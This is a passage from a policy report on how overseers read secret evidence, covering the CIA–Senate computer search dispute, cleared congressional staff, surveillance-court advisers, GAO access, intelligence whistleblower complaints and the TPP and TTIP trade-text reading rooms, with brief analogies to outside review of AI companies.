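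He then appointed the accountability board, which rejected most of Buckley's conclusions and recommended no discipline. The board accepted that reading the staff's e-mails was inappropriate, but it considered the five employees' actions reasonable because there was no signed agreement, the CIA had a legal duty to protect its secrets, and staff had clicked through the login warning. The board also cited earlier searches of the committee's side by CIA employees, sometimes at the staff's request.

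The board was right that the letters did not cover a suspected breach, but its case for the search is weaker. Committee staff authorise a search by asking for it, and they did not authorise this one. The technicians also reported what they found to lawyers, although the June 2 letter barred them from sharing it. In its account of the correspondence, the board quoted Panetta's comment about CIA access to the wider system but left out his promise about the committee's drive. Feinstein said no login warning could change an agreement between the committee and the CIA.

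Neither verdict came from a neutral outsider. Brennan chose the board, while Buckley worked for the CIA and had once been a Democratic congressional staffer, as The Washington Times (2015) noted.

### Safeguards for a room the holder runs

An organization that runs the reading room for its own evidence can watch what readers search for, alter the collection, and later dispute what the readers were entitled to see. This applies to a company such as OpenAI hosting outside investigators as much as to an intelligence agency.

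A numbered inventory, with a copy held by the Senate, would have exposed the 2010 removals as soon as anyone compared it with the files on the network. Each entry could include a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The inventory would also have shown whether the CIA had ever formally released the Panetta review. To prevent removals as well as detect them, the system would have had to require approval from both sides before anyone could withdraw a document.

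The committee's drafts and e-mails should have been kept on a separate computer run by Senate technicians. The CIA could still have logged activity on the machine that held its own documents, and it had reason to. According to the board, monitoring had caught one staff member trying to get around a print restriction, and another incident had led to a staff member's removal from the team. But opening those logs should have required an officer from each side to be present.

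The CIA's board recommended signed terms on monitoring and security incidents, quarterly reviews, and separate officers for running a network and overseeing its security. Clear terms might have stopped the January search, but even with these changes the CIA would still have held the logs.

The search fault was easier to prevent. Limiting the search tool to released documents would have been enough, and a test from a committee user's account would probably have revealed the problem in 2009. CIA technicians did not set up a dummy account with a committee staff member's permissions until January 2014, when they were investigating the staff.

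The CIA and the committee needed a rule about documents released by mistake, and someone outside both institutions to apply it. In the dispute over the Panetta Review, that person could have kept a sealed copy of the review while deciding whether the committee was entitled to it. Staff would then not have had to choose between following the exit procedure and preserving the evidence. A rule against referrals by officials whose own conduct was under review would have prevented the acting general counsel from making one.

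Feinstein would have preferred to read the documents in the Senate, where the CIA could not have withdrawn them electronically. But the CIA had agreed to show unredacted records only if they stayed in its own building. If the committee had insisted on using its own offices, it might have had to go to court to get them.

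## Cleared staff and technical experts who help overseers read

A legislator who visits a reading room alone for an hour is much less likely to notice that something is missing than the Senate's full-time investigators were at the CIA's site. She has to recognise the page that matters, work out what the holder left out, and ask for it precisely enough to get it.

Suppose an AI company shows a legislator a report in which its model failed a hacking test in 95 of 100 runs. She may well find that reassuring, but the report could mislead her even if every number in it is right. An engineer beside her would ask for the transcripts of the five successes. He would also ask whether the model had the tools and time a real attacker would have, whether the company tested the version it later released, and whether anyone discarded runs before counting.

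### Who in Congress may have a cleared aide

Each representative may have two cleared aides, and neither may have access to SCI through a job in the member's personal office, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sharing an aide with a committee does not get round this, because the House counts shared staff as personal staff. The ban covers even aides who already have SCI access from the military reserves or an earlier job, as AGI's *FY2027 Legislative Branch Appropriations Proposals* (2026) points out. (AGI here is a group that proposes reforms to Congress, not a kind of AI.)

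Senators can also have two cleared aides, plus one cleared official on loan from an agency and one cleared system administrator. A senator who sits on the Armed Services, Foreign Relations or Homeland Security committee, or on either of two appropriations subcommittees, can have a third aide, and party leaders can waive the limits. Since 2021, each senator has been able to nominate one personal aide for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

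Committees have more freedom to clear staff. The chair decides which posts need clearances, and full-time committee staff can get SCI access. But most of them owe their jobs to the committee's leaders, so a junior member who distrusts the leaders' view has no cleared aide of her own to ask. The Senate Intelligence Committee addresses this by letting each member choose one cleared committee aide, but the House Intelligence Committee does not, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* from the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

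Both chambers' security rules also cover consultants and contractors, and the Senate lets them see classified material on the same security terms as staff. A Senate committee that needed an AI specialist could therefore hire one for a single inquiry without changing any rule.

### Getting a clearance

A House member or committee chair requests a clearance for an aide by writing to the Sergeant at Arms, the chamber's chief security officer. The aide has 30 days to complete the paperwork. An executive branch agency then investigates the aide and decides whether to grant the clearance, and the House's security office briefs the aide before he sees any classified material. Senators write to the Office of Senate Security instead. Congressional staff cannot get the interim clearances that let some executive branch employees start work early.

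Congressional staff can wait a year or more, AGI reports, which is half of a representative's term. The House Sergeant at Arms did once compile a report on waiting times, but marked it as controlled information, so the public has only executive branch figures for comparison:

- Agencies took an average of 206 days over initial Top Secret clearances in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO).
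- The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the same 206 days for what it calls high-risk cases, and shows a fall to 148 days by early 2026. The target is now 75.
- Contractors' Top Secret clearances took 227 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

All three figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. They are also rough, since the GAO found that more than 60 percent of the government's 2024 timing data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. Even with the shortest of these times, an inquiry that must report within three months can use only people who already hold clearances.

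A cleared aide must also have a need to know, and Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides that. POGO explains that congressional rules leave the decision to the congressional office concerned, while the executive branch says it belongs to the agency that produced the information. Under the executive branch's view, an agency under review can accept an aide's clearance and still refuse to share the file.

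### The argument over numbers

Reformers want every member to have one aide with SCI access. Smithberger (2019), in *Testimony of Mandy Smithberger, Director of the Center for Defense Information*, told the House that many members of its national security committees were overseeing the executive branch "blindfolded". Representative Susan Davis complained that agencies often shared SCI with foreign partners but could not share it with vetted House aides who were US citizens (Davis, 2019). The R Street Institute argued that a lower clearance is a poor substitute because Secret material often gives only a cursory account of a program.

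The case against clearing more staff and experts is that they might leak, and each new reader also gives foreign spies another target. This concern dates back at least to the late 1970s, when the CIA's director and the Speaker of the House agreed to change how many personal aides could hold clearances, as part of a government-wide effort to cut the total number held. In 1978, 431 people working for Congress and its support agencies had access to compartmented material.

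The R Street Institute answered that 435 more cleared aides would add little to the more than one million executive branch employees and contractors who already held Top Secret clearances with SCI access. That overstates the comparison, since the institute's own footnote shows that the million includes people with Top Secret clearances but no SCI access. The risk also depends on the range of secrets each person might see, and a legislator's aide might ask about anything, while an agency analyst usually sees only a narrow range.

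AGI notes that Top Secret and SCI eligibility rest on the same background investigation. Representatives' offices already employ people who have passed it, so the reform would mostly give vetted people access to more documents. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. POGO's *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers* estimates that a first TS/SCI clearance costs about $5,000, or roughly $2.2 million for the whole House.

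In 2019 only 37 senators had an aide with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and all of those aides had it through committees. Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push* reports that Senator Chris Murphy pressed for a change but needed the support of the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, who opposed it. In November 2021 McConnell's successor, Chuck Schumer, announced that each senator could have one aide apply for a top secret/SCI clearance. The Hill's *Senators' personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) reports that these places were in addition to the existing ones.

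The House has refused similar requests for a decade, including some from members of its own intelligence committee. Eight of them asked for $125,000 in 2016 to clear personal aides, according to The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Pushes for Staff Access to Classified Information* (2016). By 2019, about half the committee had signed a letter with the same aim. AGI was still asking for the change in March 2026. A much narrower House resolution, proposed since 2025, would exempt some aides who serve in the armed forces from the limit of two.

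### Advisers to the surveillance court

A cleared aide may know Congress well but know nothing about software. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in secret, can call on outside advisers who understand the technology. The court normally hears only the government's side, since the target of an order gets no notice or hearing, so the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 gave its judges these advisers, known as amici curiae, or friends of the court.

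The presiding judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and its appeals court choose a panel of at least five people who have legal or technical expertise and are eligible for classified access. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* listed twelve panel members in 2023. The court appoints an adviser when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate, and can ask for technical help in other cases. The first adviser was Preston Burton, a defence lawyer known for representing accused spies, as The Intercept's *Secret Surveillance Court Picks First Outsider* (2015) reported. The court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* also lists technologists, including Ben Johnson of Obsidian Security and Robert T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

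A standing panel of advisers saves months. In one matter, the government submitted draft papers on December 11, 2020, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appointed advisers three days later (*Order Appointing Amicus Curiae*, 2020). In an earlier case, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) gave the clerk five days to make a list of documents available. It also treated the adviser as court personnel for security purposes, so the adviser followed the court's procedures rather than rules written for the case by the agency whose surveillance was in question.

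By law, an adviser may read the government's application, past rulings and whatever else the judge considers relevant. An adviser cannot search an agency's files, so if the government's papers omit something, the adviser has to infer it from what is there. By the end of 2025 the U.S. Code also confined advisers to "the specific issues identified by the court". This limit is awkward for a technologist, who may find that the real fault lies in a part of the system the court did not ask about.

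Advisers report to the court and have no client. They may discuss a case with other panel members if the judge thinks it relevant to their work, but may not take a classified question to a university colleague, even the leading expert on it.

### The Government Accountability Office

The GAO audits the government for Congress. Unlike the court's advisers, its staff can ask agencies for records, interview officials, and make further requests when an answer does not make sense. The GAO chooses its own analysts for a review, usually after a committee has asked for one, and trains and clears them as permanent employees.

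The GAO's access is weakest at the intelligence agencies. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, the agencies are to cooperate with the GAO in general. As a rule, though, they are to withhold information for reviews of intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence operations and funding, on the ground that the intelligence committees oversee those subjects.

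That leaves the GAO mostly with management questions. Czyz mentions a current GAO review of how intelligence agencies run automated checks on people who already hold clearances, with a report due in autumn 2026. Such reviews are useful, but an employee who reported that an agency had misused an AI system to select surveillance targets could not count on the GAO to read the system's logs.

GAO staff must keep records as confidential as the agency that supplied them must, and they face the same penalties for disclosure. They can still report their findings to Congress, in a classified version if necessary, so the findings reach people who never entered the reading room. The agency that holds the records usually sees a draft first. For example, the Defense Department reviewed Czyz's testimony and sent technical comments, which the GAO included where it thought appropriate. This review catches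 mistakes and secrets included by accident, but it also gives the department time to prepare its reply.

### Ties, isolation and scarcity

The people who best understand a holder's systems have often worked for the holder. David Kris, who is on the surveillance court's panel, once ran the Justice Department division that brings the government's applications to that court. He knows what a complete application should contain, but a sceptic could fairly wonder how hard he would be on former colleagues. The problem is worse in AI, where a qualified reader may own shares in the company under review or work for its rival. Reviewers may also be paid by the company they review, as Huawei paid cleared reviewers in Britain to inspect its code.

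It helps if overseers choose their own experts and the experts declare their financial interests and past employers. The surveillance court's judges choose their own advisers, but only from people the executive branch has found eligible for access to classified information. An official could keep out a troublesome expert by denying that eligibility, and the reasons might never become public.

Secrecy also keeps experts from catching errors in the usual ways, such as showing a confusing log to a colleague. Cleared defence lawyers have a similar difficulty, because they may not discuss some evidence even with their own clients. When there is only one reader, such as the person Germany's government appointed to examine a secret list for a parliamentary inquiry, nobody on the overseer's side can check the reading. Two experts who can talk to each other inside the room are much more useful than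 one, particularly if they come from different employers.

Few cleared staff understand AI, though there is almost no public evidence on how many do. The House does not publish how many of its aides hold clearances or what they know, and the government's vetting reports cover processing times and case numbers. The House's 2026 spending bill for the 2027 budget year would eliminate more than 1,000 GAO jobs, according to the *FY27 Legislative Branch Summary* from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the bill. That figure covers the whole agency and not just its technologists, but Congress would find it hard to build AI expertise at GAO while the agency was losing that many staff.

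The shortage of cleared people matters less when the evidence is an ordinary company secret, because no one needs a security clearance to read it. An overseer can then recruit AI specialists from universities and nonprofit laboratories without waiting 148 days or more for a clearance. The overseer still has to find someone who does not depend on the company for a salary, a research grant or future access to its models.

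## How classified whistleblower complaints reach Congress

Overseers often learn that a secret document exists only because someone who works with it tells them. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives people in US intelligence a lawful way to do this without smuggling anything out. An employee takes a complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it, and the agency's head passes it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. This process gives the agency some influence over how the complaint reaches Congress, even when the complaint is about the agency's head.

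This was a compromise. The Senate had passed a bill that let employees take classified evidence of wrongdoing directly to Congress, and the Clinton administration objected that it infringed on the President's control over national security secrets. The House then wrote a version in which the agency head learns of the complaint first and gives instructions on security.

### The steps in current law

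The Act put much the same procedure into the laws governing several inspectors general. FBI staff, for example, go to the Justice Department's inspector general, while the text published by GovInfo sends employees of some smaller agencies to whichever inspector general is appropriate. In 2010 Congress added an Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works under the general supervision of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. The two best-known complaints both went to that office. Its procedure, in the current text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 3033. Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, has these steps:

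1. An employee of an intelligence agency, or of one of its contractors, reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general in writing. Former employees may do so too, if the matter dates from their time in the job. If the employee cannot write the complaint down, the inspector general must make a record of an oral one.
2. The inspector general decides within 14 calendar days whether the complaint appears credible. The period starts when the employee confirms an intention to report to Congress. Under the older law it started when the complaint arrived.
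3. If the complaint appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the DNI, who must forward it to both intelligence committees within 7 calendar days and may add comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or sends the DNI an inaccurate version, the employee may contact either committee directly. The employee must first give the DNI a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan, through the inspector general, and must then obtain and follow the DNI's directions on how to make contact securely.

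The inspector general must also tell the employee about each action within three days of taking it.

An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy. Lying to members of Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, wilfully withholding such a fact from them, and punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern also count. Within the executive branch, only the inspector general may decide whether a complaint qualifies.

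The law protects a person who discloses classified material to the inspector general, even if they had no authority to see it, provided the disclosure follows security procedures. The rules against removing or keeping documents still apply. Complainants may also tell any member or staff of the two committees that they have filed a complaint and the date they filed it. A legislator can then start asking questions, but with little information to guide them.

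The seven-day limit covers only forwarding a complaint. The Debrief points out that the law sets no deadline for giving an employee security directions. Courts may not review what the DNI or the inspector general does under the procedure.

### Protection against reprisal

The 1998 Act created a channel to Congress but gave employees no remedy if their agency punished them for using it. Section 3033 now forbids reprisals against anyone who complains to the inspector general, unless the person knew the complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true. The inspector general must generally keep the person's identity confidential. The section contains no procedure for a dismissed employee to get the job back.

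Most federal employees can take a retaliation case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, but employees of the intelligence agencies cannot. Their protection comes mainly from a 2012 presidential directive and later statutes, which forbid agencies to retaliate through personnel decisions or by revoking security clearances. The clearance rules are at least as important as the personnel rules, because an intelligence officer cannot do the job without a clearance.

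An employee who has exhausted the agency's own review can ask the Intelligence Community's inspector general for an external review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel recommends a remedy, and the agency head decides whether to adopt it. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records that the office moved these panels to its lawyers in February 2026 to speed them up and make the legal analysis more rigorous. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, testified to the House committee that the office handled five requests for panels in the six months to March (*Statement for the Record*, 2026).

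### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, then the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. It alleged that President Trump had used a July 25 phone call to press Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election. It also alleged that White House officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for especially sensitive secrets. The officer had not heard the call and relied largely on other officials' accounts.

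Atkinson found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and on August 26, the fourteenth day, he sent it to the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire. Maguire had until September 2 to forward it to Congress. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead, and on September 3 the department's Office of Legal Counsel advised him that he did not have to forward it.

The opinion relied on the definition of an urgent concern, which at the time had to relate to an intelligence activity within the DNI's "responsibility and authority". The office reasoned that a president's diplomatic call was not such an activity, so the complaint was not an urgent concern and the seven-day duty did not apply. It considered a referral to the Justice Department the proper way to handle a possible crime. Atkinson disagreed, but the law gave him no way to bypass Maguire and send the complaint to Congress.

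He could tell the committees that a complaint existed, and did so on September 9 without revealing its contents. The House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, subpoenaed Maguire. Newspapers then reported that the complaint concerned Trump and Ukraine, the Speaker of the House announced an impeachment inquiry, and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. On September 25 the White House sent it to the Capitol, where members of the intelligence committees read it in secure rooms. A declassified version, with few redactions, was public the next morning.

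The committees received the complaint 44 days after it was filed, more than twice the 21 days the statute allows for a credible complaint. They received it because of political pressure, much of it from the press, that most complaints about obscure programs would never attract.

Congress later changed the definition of an urgent concern, which now relates to an intelligence activity "of the Federal Government", whether or not the DNI is responsible for it. The inspector general's decision on urgency is now final within the executive branch, so a DNI can no longer rely on the Justice Department to overrule it. If the DNI refused to forward a complaint, though, the employee still could not count on a court to intervene.

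After the Senate acquitted Trump, he fired Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later Gabbard, by then the DNI, asked the Justice Department to investigate the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it, according to *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment* (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, 2026). Her office said Atkinson had not followed policy. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said there had been no misconduct and the referral would deter future whistleblowers. A review panel is little help against a criminal referral, because a referral is neither a personnel decision nor a clearance decision.

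### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

Gabbard was the subject of a complaint. An intelligence employee gave the inspector general's office a one-page version in mid-April 2025 and completed the filing on May 21, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers. The complaint alleged that someone had a political motive for limiting who could read a highly classified intelligence report. It also alleged that an agency's lawyers, again for political reasons, had not told the Justice Department about a possible crime.

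News organisations traced the complaint to an NSA intercept of two foreign nationals discussing Iran and someone close to Trump. The Guardian reported that Gabbard took a paper copy of the intelligence to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA not to publish its report. Nextgov/FCW could not verify this (*Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*). Gabbard's office said everything she did was within her legal authority.

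On June 4, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, she found that the allegation about restricting the report did not appear credible. She still could not assess the one about the unreported crime. Her office closed the file that month without investigating further.

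The employee still had the right to approach the committees. The employee had already asked for security directions on June 6, and the inspector general's office passed the request to Gabbard's lawyers the same day. The office then asked about the directions at least monthly, according to a letter from Fox to the committees that Bertrand (2026) reported on in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about the June 9 finding, and that they learned of it from the same letter eight months later. If that is right, the inspector general's office probably missed its three-day deadline for telling complainants what it has done.

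Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, became inspector general in October 2025. He wrote that he would probably not have found the complaint an urgent concern, but that he "must respect the lawful determination" of his predecessor, Johnson. AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) reports that both inspectors general found the allegation about restricting the report not credible.

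On January 30, 2026, Gabbard approved showing the complaint to the congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight. Fox hand-delivered it to Congress on the evening of Monday, February 2, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. Bertrand dates the group's access to February 3. Several members and their staff read the complaint and returned it. They were not allowed to take notes, and much of the text was redacted.

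### Who caused the delay

Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. She said she had never possessed it and first saw it about two weeks before she publicly defended herself on February 7. Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* quotes her as saying that the inspector general kept it in a safe because the employee "chose to include highly sensitive information" instead of merely citing the intelligence report. Martina's *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress* reports her saying that she learned only on December 4 that she needed to give directions, and then took "immediate action". She told Fox that her acting general counsel had never informed her.

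Fox added in his letter that the classification was complex, the government had shut down in the meantime, and Gabbard's office had lost some of its leaders. The Independent reported that the White House had also reviewed the complaint for executive privilege. Fox called the underlying intelligence the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent-concern complaint. The office had needed to carry a complaint to Congress by hand only once before, in 2020.

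The employee's lawyers called the delay deliberate obstruction. They had written to Gabbard directly on November 21, in addition to the requests made through the inspector general. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law required her to send the complaint within 21 days and that she had tried to bury it.

Gabbard says the 21-day limit applies only to complaints that the inspector general finds both urgent and credible, and hers is probably the better reading. Under the statute, the inspector general must send the DNI the complaint "upon making such a determination", which could mean a determination either way. But if the DNI had to forward every complaint, employees would have little need for a separate right to approach the committees themselves.

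The argument does not apply to the directions, because the statute requires them specifically for complaints that have not been found credible. Her office's lawyers had the request for six months before she says she heard of it, and the action she describes as immediate took another 57 days. She may not have known about the request during those six months, in which case a lawyer's silence was enough to delay a complaint about the lawyer's boss.

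According to AP, the allegation about the unreported crime was against Gabbard's own general counsel. If that is right, the requests for directions went to the office accused in the complaint. But Fox's letter, as the employee's lawyers quote it, refers only to the general counsel of "the responsible IC element", meaning one of the intelligence agencies.

The two sides also disagree about how compartmented information got into the complaint. The lawyers say that their client deliberately left it out of the first page, and that the inspector general's investigators then asked for the evidence and specified where and how to submit it. A complaint that only cites a report can be sent at a lower classification, but whoever reads it must then get the report from the agency.

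### The missing directions and the missing report

Gabbard's office considered the matter closed after the Gang of Eight's visit. Its general counsel wrote to the employee's lawyers that the office had satisfied the requirements for notifying Congress, and that the employee could still tell Congress only that a complaint existed. One of the lawyers, Andrew Bakaj, had offered to brief certain lawmakers or their aides. The general counsel warned in the letter that Bakaj or his client could break the law by "divulging or mishandling classified information" and face criminal charges.

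Bakaj and his colleague Mark Zaid replied on February 11 that they wanted to brief the full committees and were waiting for directions on how to do so lawfully. The statute supports them on the employee's rights, since it allows the employee to submit "the complaint or information" to the committees, not just tell them it exists, and does not limit that right to complaints fit for the Gang of Eight. They demanded directions by February 13 and threatened to sue, although they conceded that the law sets no deadline. To sue, they would also have had to overcome the ban on judicial review, perhaps by arguing that it covers actions but not a failure to act.

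The readers in Congress split along party lines. Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republicans who chair the two committees, called the complaint not credible and politically motivated. Klepper (2026) noted in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* that this made it unlikely to go further. Warner and Himes still had questions. Bakaj said that nobody could fairly reach Cotton's conclusion from such a heavily redacted text, an objection that would also apply to a finding that the complaint was credible.

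Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report itself, which would have helped settle the matter. Gabbard's office replied that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. In a February 24 letter, Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for such a report and asked whether the President had made the claim personally. They pointed out that the privilege normally protects the deliberations of a president and his senior advisers, but press reports said the intercepted conversation was about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, who held no senior post in the administration. They could not check those reports without seeing the document.

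The employee had still not received directions when they wrote, more than eight months after first asking. Gabbard had left office by July 30, 2026, when Cushing and Masnick's site, Techdirt, described her departure. The statute places the duty to give directions on whoever holds the post, so it did not end when she left.

### Relying on the agency complained about

The procedure is weakest where the employee has to wait for the DNI's directions. The wait can be indefinite, but an employee who goes to the committees without the directions loses the procedure's protection and risks prosecution. Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard's conflict of interest — and hypocrisy* (2026), by a lawyer who has represented an intelligence whistleblower, emphasizes this conflict, although it mistakenly assigns the seven-day deadline for forwarding a complaint to the inspector general instead of the DNI.

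The parallel law for other agencies partly addresses conflicts of interest. An agency head who recognises one must return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the DNI instead. Section 3033 has no such clause for the DNI.

It is reasonable to consult the agency for a few days, because its security officers know which details would expose a source and a committee's staff may not. That expertise doesn't justify giving the agency a veto. Congress could give the DNI a week to provide directions and let the committees' security directors provide them if the DNI doesn't. The agency that produced the intelligence behind the Gabbard complaint had standing guidance that limited sharing to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight. That guidance was too narrow for the employee's purposes, but it would have given the officials a starting point in June.

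The inspector general depends on the agencies as well. The statute gives the office "direct access" to records whatever their classification, but agencies run their own computer systems and the office cannot subpoena them. The *Semiannual Report* acknowledges that investigators must often get records through officials who work closely with the people under investigation, or even from those people themselves. The DNI may also stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, though she must give the committees her reasons within seven days. In May 2025, while the employee was still completing the complaint, Gabbard placed an adviser who reported to her inside the inspector general's office, according to a Washington Post article that the lawyers quote. Her press secretary said the adviser had found evidence of politicisation there.

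Fox told the House committee in June 2026 that his office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years, and that he had found "systemic delays" in how it handled them. He was asking Congress for criminal investigators and stronger powers, so he had a reason to stress the obstacles, but he gave a specific example. In January 2026 he received a complaint about one agency's investigation of employees in the DNI's office. He asked that agency's inspector general for any related records. The inspector general's office said there were none, although it had begun a review of the same matter eight days earlier. Fox still had to rule on the complaint on the fourteenth day, without being confident that his investigators had the evidence they needed.

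## Reading rooms for the TPP and TTIP trade texts

Governments also use reading rooms for documents that neither reveal intelligence sources nor contain allegations of wrongdoing. In 2015 and 2016, American and European legislators had to visit guarded rooms to read the drafts of two trade agreements. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a proposed deal between the United States and 11 other countries. The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), under negotiation since 2013, would have covered the United States and the European Union. Both dealt extensively with matters of domestic law, including copyright, labour standards and food safety, and legislators expected to vote on the final agreements.

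### Secrecy to protect bargaining

Unlike an intelligence report kept secret from adversaries, a draft trade agreement has already been read by the other side. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this point in a May 2015 debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 1381* (2015), and argued that publishing the text therefore could not weaken the American position.

The better defence of secrecy is that it protects negotiators from opponents at home. Robert Mnookin, who heads Harvard Law School's negotiation program, told NPR that negotiators have to propose concessions before they know what they will get in return, and that opponents would block those concessions first if they were proposed in public (*A Trade Deal Read In Secret By Only Few (Or Maybe None)*, carried by KPBS, 2015). Senator Orrin Hatch, who managed the trade bill in the Senate, compared the talks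 to a union negotiating a contract with management.

Warren had also heard people say that the text should stay secret because the public would oppose it, and she considered that expected opposition a reason to publish. Mnookin's argument is uncomfortably close to the one she rejected, since both depend on keeping opponents uninformed while the terms are being negotiated. His is easier to accept if legislators can still change the agreement after they and the public have read it. The rules for the TPP did not allow such changes.

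### The room in the Capitol

Members of Congress read the TPP draft in a soundproof room in the Capitol basement. They gave up their phones at the door, and an official from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency negotiating the deal, watched them read. Staff handed over the text one section at a time, according to a Politico account quoted in Common Dreams' *Secrecy Over TPP Fuels Growing Opposition in Congress* (2015). The room had no computer for looking things up. Senator Sherrod Brown said a confused reader could only ask the USTR official, whose agency wanted Congress to approve the deal.

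Aides could enter the reading room only if they had a security clearance and their member of Congress was present, as The Nation's *Congress Is Sick of the Secrecy Around the TPP* reported. Senator Joe Manchin told the Senate that his trade specialist had no clearance, so Manchin could neither bring him nor discuss the text with him afterwards. Members also could not consult outside lawyers or industry experts.

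Readers had to leave their notes behind. The Intercept (2015) reported that Senator Barbara Boxer recalled a guard first telling her she could not take notes, then saying she could but would have to hand them over. The notes she left behind could show what worried her, as a search log could.

A company with a seat on a government trade advisory committee could advise the negotiators on a clause that a senator could not show to a lawyer of her choice. The government had 28 such committees, and the 16 for industry included members from Apple, General Electric and Walmart, according to The Intercept (2015). Other committees represent labour, environmental and consumer groups, and by law, each adviser's access depends on the subjects he or she represents.

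The number of members who read the draft is not public. The House and Senate security offices, which supervised the reading, would not tell The Intercept (2015) who had come. Brown bet that none of his colleagues had finished the draft and admitted that he had not. Hatch himself said during the debate that he did not fully know what was in the TPP.

### What the 2015 trade law changed

President Obama signed the Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act on June 29, 2015, renewing trade promotion authority, or "fast track". The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* explains that under this authority, Congress considers the bill implementing a trade agreement on an expedited timetable. Members cannot amend the bill, and it needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

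In return, the law gave members a right to read. USTR must provide any member who asks with relevant negotiating documents, including classified ones, under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*. USTR's *Guidelines for Consultation and Engagement* then set out who could see draft agreements:

- every member of Congress;
- cleared professional staff of the two committees responsible for trade, Senate Finance and House Ways and Means;
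- cleared staff of other committees, for text within their committee's jurisdiction;
- cleared personal aides of members of the two trade committees;
- any other member's cleared personal aide, if the member came too.

USTR acknowledged that some of its guidelines described existing practice. Members had been reading the TPP draft for months before the law passed, so the law's main effect was to give them a right to access they had previously received as a courtesy. Neither the law nor the guidelines gave readers a right to take their notes away or consult an uncleared specialist. The law gave USTR 120 days to write the guidelines, until late October 2015, but the 12 countries had concluded the TPP at the start of that month.

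USTR must now put an agreement online at least 60 days before the President signs it, so the public has a guaranteed period to read it. By then the negotiators have finished, and Congress can only accept or reject the whole agreement. Warren and Manchin proposed that the President publish the draft, with its disagreements marked in brackets, 60 days before Congress voted on fast track. They pointed out that President George W. Bush had published such a draft of the Free Trade Area of the Americas in 2001, with the positions of 34 countries. Hatch's objection blocked their request to pass the bill without a vote. The 2001 release shows that a government can publish a draft, but it is weaker evidence that publication does no harm, because those talks later collapsed.

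### How access widened in Europe

The most sensitive TTIP papers were the consolidated texts, which set EU and US proposals side by side for each chapter. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, began publishing its own positions in 2015. The US government kept its proposals secret and asked the EU to protect any document that contained them.

At first, only a few members of the European Parliament could read the consolidated TTIP texts, which the Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* restricted to people on an access list. The Parliament had one copy of each text in a room with two seats, and normally admitted one reader at a time for up to two hours. Unlike senators in Washington, readers could take away handwritten notes on watermarked paper.

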